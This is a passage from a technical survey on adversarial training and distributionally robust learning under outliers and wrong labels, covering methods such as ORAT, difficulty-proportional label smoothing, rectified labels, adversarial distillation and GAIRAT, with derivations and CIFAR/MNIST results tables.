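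The penalty does not depend on the data, so outliers can affect the objective only through the average loss. The formulation reduces to ordinary outlier-robust learning when $\rho = 0$, since the penalty disappears, and to standard Wasserstein-1 DRO when there are no outliers. It also avoids the steeper loss that reweighting DRO produces, because every clean example keeps its original weight.

### A robust mean inside the optimizer

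The learner still has to minimize the average clean loss with contaminated data. Li and colleagues rewrite the loss on each example as a maximum over slopes,

$$\ell_y(u) = \max_{|s| \le L} \{ s u - \ell_y^*(s) \},$$

where $u$ is the score and $\ell_y^*$ is the convex conjugate of the loss. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{s_1, \dots, s_n} \; \theta^\top\Big(\frac1n \sum_i s_i x_i\Big) - \frac1n\sum_i \ell_{y_i}^*(s_i) + \rho L\|\theta\|_*.$$

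For a given set of slopes, $\theta$ meets the data only through the average of the vectors $s_i x_i$. Robust statistics has efficient methods for estimating an average of vectors when some of them are corrupt. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Multiply each input by a slope extrapolated from the previous two rounds.
2. Estimate the average of these vectors with a robust method.
3. Update $\theta$ using this estimate and the penalty.
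4. Update each slope $s_i$ using example $i$ as it stands, corrupted or not.

The last step needs no protection because a corrupted example can affect only its own slope, and the resulting vector $s_i x_i$ was already among the corrupted vectors that the robust estimate can tolerate. In the proof, Li and colleagues compare the algorithm with an idealized one that runs on clean data with small errors in its averages, and show by induction that both produce the same $\theta$ in every round.

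The robust estimate finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, lowers the weight of those farthest from the mean along it, and repeats this until it has removed enough weight. In an example that Li and colleagues use against DORO, the clean data come from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, so nearly every clean point is about 10 units from the origin, and 10% of the data are outliers placed at 10 on the first axis. The ordinary mean is then off by 1. The outliers are 9 units from it, while clean points are typically about 10 units away, so trimming by squared distance, as DORO does for this loss, would discard clean points first. The robust estimate can detect the outliers because the variance along the first axis is about 9.9, compared with 0.9 in every other direction.

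If the covariance of the clean inputs is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the worst-case loss of the result exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sigma L \|\theta^\star\|_2 \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

with high probability, where $\theta^\star$ is the best solution. The required number of examples is of order $d \log d/\varepsilon$, multiplied by the square of a limit on the size of $\theta$. Reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound. The square root has the same origin as in the bound for free relocation.

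The guarantee covers a narrow class of problems. It excludes neural networks because their losses are not convex in the parameters. It also excludes squared error, whose worst case over a Wasserstein-1 ball is infinite, and switching to Wasserstein-2 produces a square root of the average loss that the algorithm can't handle. The factor $\|\theta^\star\|_2$ can also be large. For a support vector machine, Li and colleagues remove this factor with a further assumption on the data, but the error is then of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which at 1% contamination is 0.32 instead of 0.1. The main text reports no experiments, so the size of the constants in practice is unclear.

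The robust step also helps less with wrong labels than with damaged inputs. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong but all the inputs are clean, each wrong label changes its example's slope by at most $2L$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the ordinary average of the vectors $s_i x_i$ then changes by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in any direction, which is the same order as the robust estimate's guarantee. Most of the protection against a wrong label, such as the egret labeled "crane", therefore comes from the limit on the slope of the loss.

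## Adversarial training that trims, softens or relaxes the worst case

Li and colleagues' guarantee does not cover neural networks, the models that most often need adversarial training. For these models, researchers have tried simpler changes to the objective. They trim the examples with the highest losses, soften the labels of hard examples, or require correct predictions on most perturbations instead of all.

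### Trimming after the attack

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, apply the average of ranked range loss to adversarial training. Their method, ORAT, first perturbs every input with PGD. Let $\phi_{[j]}(\theta)$ be the $j$-th highest loss after the attack. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k} \phi_{[j]}(\theta).$$

ORAT drops the $m$ highest losses because they probably come from outliers. It also drops the $n-k$ lowest, to shift the focus of training from the majority to small subgroups. Dropping low losses may also prevent robust overfitting, as leaving out small-loss examples did in Yu and colleagues' experiments. With $m = 0$ and $k = n$, ORAT is ordinary adversarial training.

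Ranking the whole training set at every step would be slow, so ORAT replaces the ranking with two numbers, a lower cutoff $\eta$ and a width $\omega$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{k-m}{n}\,\eta+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\omega-\big(\omega-(\phi_i-\eta)_+\big)_+\right].$$

An example affects $\theta$ only if its loss lies between $\eta$ and $\eta+\omega$. Suppose the ten losses from the derivations are losses under attack, with $m=1$ and $k=3$. Setting $\eta=0.2$ and $\omega=2$ gives a sum of $0.4+18-17.2=1.2$. Dividing by $k-m=2$ shows that the objective is again 0.6.

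Training adjusts both numbers after each batch. If more than $(k-m)/n$ of the batch lies in the range, $\eta$ rises and excludes more easy examples. If less than $(n-m)/n$ of the batch lies below the upper cutoff, $\omega$ grows and readmits some examples with high losses. Each update takes almost no compute compared with the attack.

Ranking losses after the attack can change which examples ORAT trims. The order doesn't change in a linear classifier, because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount. But in a network, the attack may raise the loss on a correctly labeled crane in fog above the loss on an egret mislabeled "crane", and ORAT would then drop the crane first. A larger attack radius probably makes this mistake more common.

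### What the consistency theorem covers

A training loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the error rate. Hu, Yang and colleagues prove that ORAT is consistent for the adversarial error rate in two-class problems. They hold $\eta$ and $\omega$ at their optimal values, which they assume exist, and allow the classifier to be any measurable function.

The theorem also requires that the adversarial error rate can be brought to zero, which no classifier can achieve if 1% of the population has randomly flipped labels. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of contamination that ORAT is supposed to handle. It shows that trimming does no harm in a favorable case, but it doesn't show that trimming removes the effect of outliers.

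A further condition, that $\eta$ is smaller than $\omega$, does not always hold, although Hu, Yang and colleagues present it as a consequence of their reformulation. For example, with three losses of 5, 5.5 and 6, $m=1$ and $k=2$, the optimal $\eta$ is at least 5 and the optimal $\omega$ is at most 1.

"Outlier Robust Adversarial Training" also bounds the gap between the ORAT loss on the training sample and its value on the whole population. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of examples kept, so keeping half of them instead of all doubles it. It assumes that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and if that distribution includes outliers, the population does too. The paper leaves the case of clean draws plus $m$ arbitrary outliers to future work.

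### Results with wrong labels

Hu, Yang and colleagues gave a chosen share of training images random wrong labels and trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 under PGD at a radius of 2. The figures for 40% wrong labels are means of ten runs.

| Share of wrong labels | Adversarial training | ORAT |
|---|---|---|
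| None | 48.18 | 50.06 |
| 10% | 20.25 | 22.27 |
| 40% | 17.02 | 21.48 |

ORAT's advantage grows with the noise, and at 40% it far exceeds the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less). Standard accuracy improved even more, from 21.8% to 30.1%. When Lee and colleagues removed hard CIFAR-10 images, standard accuracy fell, but most of those images had correct labels. Trimming seems to do little harm when the labels are wrong.

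The drop from 48% to 20% in the first column is hard to explain. With standard training, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images also fell, from 73.7% to 29.6%, when 10% of the labels were wrong. Raising that share to 40% did comparatively little further harm, so the noisy runs may have differed from the clean ones in some other way. ORAT recovered only a small part of the loss.

With 20% wrong labels, Hu, Yang and colleagues also used AutoAttack. The MNIST radii are on a scale from 0 to 1.

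| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | GAIRAT | ORAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.73 | 96.78 | 97.67 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.23 | 93.57 | 95.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 44.56 | 40.82 | 45.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 23.06 | 20.57 | 23.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 17.11 | 16.54 | 19.74 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 9.89 | 9.97 | 12.22 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, ORAT's lead is only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The results were similar when label errors occurred only between particular classes, as with egrets and cranes. These scores date from 2023 and come mostly from small networks, so they are useful for comparing the methods with each other but not with current defenses.

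Trimming during training worked better than cleaning the data first. When Hu, Yang and colleagues removed high-loss images from CIFAR-100 and then ran ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD was 19.6% with 10% wrong labels, slightly lower than without the removal. With 30% wrong labels it was 17.3%, compared with 21.4% for ORAT, which trims during training. Like DORO, ORAT can restore an image it dropped by mistake, which isn't possible when images are removed beforehand.

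They chose $k$ and $m$ by grid search. A range of values beat every rival method, but a user who doesn't know the share of outliers in their data still has to find that range. The paper lists automatic selection of $k$ and $m$ as future work.

### Softer labels for harder images

Lee and colleagues keep every image and change its label. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, records how often the network misclassifies each unperturbed training image up to epoch 90, shortly before the learning-rate cut. It rescales these counts to a difficulty $h_i$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the label gives its class the probability

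$$t_i = 1-(1-t_{\min})\,h_i$$

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10 they set $t_{\min}=0.5$. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, and the hardest gets 50% for its own class and about 5.6% for each of the other nine.

With cross-entropy, each image pushes the network's score for a class up or down in proportion to the difference between the target and predicted probabilities. If the network predicts "crane" with 5% probability, that difference is 0.95 for a one-hot label and 0.45 for the softest label. The softest label also stops pushing the prediction up once it reaches 50%, while a one-hot label keeps pushing it toward 100%. So the network can learn something from the crane in fog without memorizing it. The mislabeled egret still pushes the network in the wrong direction, but less strongly and not as far.

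The table compares the method with removing the hardest 10% of images and with uniform smoothing, which softens every label equally. Each cell gives standard accuracy and robust accuracy under A³, in percent, at radius 8.

| Dataset | No change | Removal | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19 / 51.80 | 86.44 / 52.56 | 86.96 / 51.99 | 87.13 / 54.03 |
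| CIFAR-100 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 62.95 / 29.33 |
| SVHN | 92.96 / 35.20 | 92.68 / 40.87 | 92.65 / 38.44 | 92.94 / 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 66.95 / 33.12 | 66.75 / 33.15 | 66.90 / 32.05 | 66.16 / 34.75 |

Proportional smoothing beat removal on both standard and robust accuracy everywhere except in standard accuracy on STL-10. With TRADES, it beat removal on both for all four datasets. It also raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2, where removal had lowered it. Uniform smoothing softened labels by about the same amount on average but gained little on most datasets, so it matters which labels are softened.

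Lee and colleagues also tested whether lowering an image's weight works as well as softening its label. They used the same difficulty scores to scale each image's loss and got 86.1% standard and 53.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, each about a point below proportional smoothing. A low weight slows memorization, but the image still has a one-hot target.

The softness of the hardest label had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 53.2% at $t_{\min}=0.7$, 54.3% at 0.3 and 53.9% at 0.1. With ten classes, a value of 0.1 means that the hardest image's label contains no information about its class. Standard accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.2% over the same range, much as it did when the hardest images had random labels.

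The method comes with a theorem that the best amount of smoothing is proportional to difficulty. However, the function minimized in the proof is linear in the labels' probabilities $t_i$, each restricted to the range from 0.5 to 1, so it reaches its minimum at the ends of those ranges. Each image would then either keep its full label or get a 50–50 label, which in the proof's two-class model has the same effect as removing the image. The argument for proportional smoothing therefore depends on the experiments.

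In those experiments, robust accuracy under A³ rose from 36.0% to 39.4% on CIFAR-10's five harder classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs) and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the five easier ones. But each class has thousands of images, so these results are weak evidence that a group as small as the crane chicks would also avoid losing accuracy.

The measured gain again depends on the strength of the attack. On SVHN, proportional smoothing raised robust accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but only 6.8 under A³. Lee and colleagues see signs of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attacks that rely on them, making the network look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 2.2 points under A³ and 1.0 under RayS, an attack that does not use gradients.

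In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared proportional smoothing with older remedies for robust overfitting, using 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. A³ accuracy was 51.8% for ordinary adversarial training, 52.8% to 52.9% for two methods that use running averages of the network's predictions as labels, and 53.5% for distillation combined with averaging the network's weights over training. Proportional smoothing reached 54.0%, and 55.9% with weight averaging. It helped less when added to stronger training methods, gaining about half a point both with a method that perturbs the network's weights during training and with one that uses a million generated images.

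### Labels from the network's own predictions

Dong, Liu and Shang soften labels to correct the mismatch that, in their account, perturbation creates between an image and its label. They first run adversarial training once to obtain a teacher network. A second network of the same design then trains on labels that combine the teacher's prediction for the perturbed image $x'$ with the original one-hot label $y$:

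$$\text{label}(x') = a\,f_{\text{teacher}}(x';T) + (1-a)\,y.$$

The teacher divides its scores by the temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities, so a value above 1 makes its prediction less confident. Dong, Liu and Shang choose $T$ and the mixing share $a$ to minimize the cross-entropy on perturbed validation images. Over a whole population, cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions equal the true label probabilities, so it indicates how well the combined labels match those probabilities, which need not be known for any image. On CIFAR-10, this method gave $T=1.47$ and $a=0.8$.

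If a teacher network gives each of the three photographs labeled "crane" a 5% chance of being a crane and assigns the other 95% to one other class, the temperature changes the 5% to about 12%, and mixing in the original label raises it to about 30%. This corrects the egret's label, most of which now goes to "egret". But if the teacher mistakes the chick for a duck, the chick's label becomes mostly "duck". Proportional smoothing would correct neither label, but it would not give the chick a confident wrong one.

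Two theorems state that some temperature $T$ and some mixing share $a$ bring the label at least as close to the truth as the unadjusted prediction. As stated, both are trivial, since $T=1$ and $a=1$ leave the prediction unchanged. The support therefore comes from the experiments. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at radius 8. The fixed setting is $T=2$ and $a=0.5$, as in earlier work on distillation.

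| Dataset | Ordinary: best → last | Fixed setting: best → last | Chosen setting: best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 → 41.42 | 48.76 → 46.33 | 49.05 → 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 → 19.75 | 25.77 → 23.58 | 26.36 → 26.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20 → 15.40 | 17.86 → 17.18 | 18.29 → 18.39 |

The late decline almost disappears, but the gain over stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint is only 1.1 to 1.7 points, and the method requires a second round of adversarial training. These scores come from the original work of 2021 and 2022, and Lee and colleagues' 2026 comparison does not include this method.

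### When a robust teacher makes the student worse

In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on the predictions of a robust teacher, which can be a different, larger network. A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces these failures to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, the study trained 60 models of each network design, using six training methods and ten random seeds. It took each model at its peak robust accuracy and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest Wide ResNet. A larger network can therefore learn most of the images that all the MobileNet-V2 models misclassified, so most of those images are not corrupted. The dependence on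 size also fits Dong, Liu and Shang's earlier finding that removing unstable images helps small networks and harms a large one.

The study's theory considers two classes and a student that cannot represent one of the robust features. Let $z$ be the student's margin on a perturbed example and $z_T$ the teacher's margin on the original. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z)-\sigma(z_T), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

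When an example's only signal is a feature the student cannot represent, $z$ starts near zero. If the teacher can't represent the feature either, $z_T=0$ and the gradient vanishes. If the teacher uses the feature and has a margin of 4, the gradient is $0.5-0.98=-0.48$. The student must then raise its margin, which it can do only by memorizing noise specific to that example. The study proves that this noise eventually overpowers the robust signal the student has learned.

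A teacher network can therefore classify an image correctly and still provide a poor training label for a particular student. The crane in fog might have a faint but reliable outline that only a large network detects. A small network trained on the large one's confident "crane" label would have to memorize the photograph, just as it would with a one-hot label.

The theory simplifies by assuming that the student can't learn some examples and that the training attack can't change the noise. It also assumes very few unlearnable examples, growing at most logarithmically with the input dimension, while real networks had thousands. But the study reports that its experiments agree with the theory, and that a teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images, which can be measured before training the student, is a strong indicator of the student's robustness.

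The choice of teacher checkpoint matters for the same reason. When a network learned from an earlier copy of itself, using the best checkpoint as the teacher reduced robust overfitting, while using the last checkpoint made it worse. By the last checkpoint, the teacher has memorized hard images and is confident about them. Proportional smoothing avoids most of this problem by measuring difficulty before the learning-rate cut. Rectified labels depend more directly on the choice of checkpoint, since a teacher that has memorized the egret as a crane would predict the same wrong label.

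### Correct predictions on most perturbations

Trimming and softening change how much an example or its label counts, but the attack stays the same. In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed a change to the attack itself, called probabilistically robust learning. The network has to be right on most perturbations within the radius, and a small share $\kappa$ may fail. With $\delta$ drawn at random from the permitted region, typically uniformly, the objective is

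$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\inf\big\{u:\Pr_\delta[\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i)>u]\le\kappa\big\}.$$

For each example, this quantile is the loss that only a share $\kappa$ of the perturbations exceeds. At $\kappa=0$, if the loss is continuous, the quantile equals the maximum loss and the objective is that of adversarial training. The quantile is awkward to minimize, but the CVaR over the perturbations, with $\alpha=\kappa$, is an upper bound that can be estimated by sampling. At $\kappa=1$, the CVaR is the average loss under random perturbations. Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 therefore moves the objective from the average case to the worst case over each example's perturbations.

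The potential gain in accuracy is large. In Lee and colleagues' feature model, let the robust feature average 2, each of 100 non-robust features average 0.5, and $r=1$. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right on 97.7% of unperturbed inputs and 84.1% of attacked ones. A classifier that gives each non-robust feature a weight of 0.1 has an average margin of 5 and is right on more than 99.99% of unperturbed inputs. Random perturbations mostly cancel out, so they shift its margin by a standard deviation of only 0.58. With $\kappa=0.05$, it still passes the test on more than 99.99% of inputs.

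An attacker, however, can move all 100 features by 1 in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 10 and makes the same classifier wrong almost every time. Damaging perturbations make up a tiny share of the permitted region, but for a linear classifier an attacker can find the worst one in a single gradient step. With equal weights on $d$ inputs, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\sqrt{3d}$ times the margin's standard deviation under random noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is 96.

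The same weakness appears when a network memorizes wrong labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, the attacker's perturbation moves an input onto a mislabeled training image. A random perturbation would almost never do this, so a network could fit many wrong labels, pass the probabilistic test and remain open to attack.

Whether ordinary adversarial training is over-pessimistic therefore depends on where the perturbations come from. If they come from sensor noise, requiring correct predictions in every direction may sacrifice accuracy to protect against perturbations that will practically never occur. This argument fails if an attacker is searching for those rare perturbations.

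### More weight near the boundary

Geometry-aware reweighting (GAIRAT), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the objective harsher instead. It counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify a training image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. This makes some sense when labels are clean, because the network already resists attacks on the other images. But the mislabeled egret needs no steps, because the network's prediction already disagrees with the label. GAIRAT therefore treats it like the most vulnerable correctly labeled image and raises its weight, much as reweighting DRO would.

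Hu, Yang and colleagues give this as the reason GAIRAT and two similar methods did worse than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when 20% or more of the labels were wrong and the radius was 2. Under AutoAttack with 20% wrong labels, GAIRAT was 3.7 points behind ordinary adversarial training at radius 2 and 2.5 points behind at radius 8. On CIFAR-100, the two were roughly level.

On MNIST, GAIRAT was slightly ahead under AutoAttack. In the repeated runs with 40% wrong labels and a radius of 0.1, it reached 96.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The harm from giving wrong labels extra weight therefore does not always exceed the benefit of emphasizing vulnerable images, at least on a dataset where most images are easy.

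GAIRAT has problems besides wrong labels. In the earlier comparison by Dong, Liu and Shang, it led under PGD but trailed by a large margin under AutoAttack, even on unaltered CIFAR-10.
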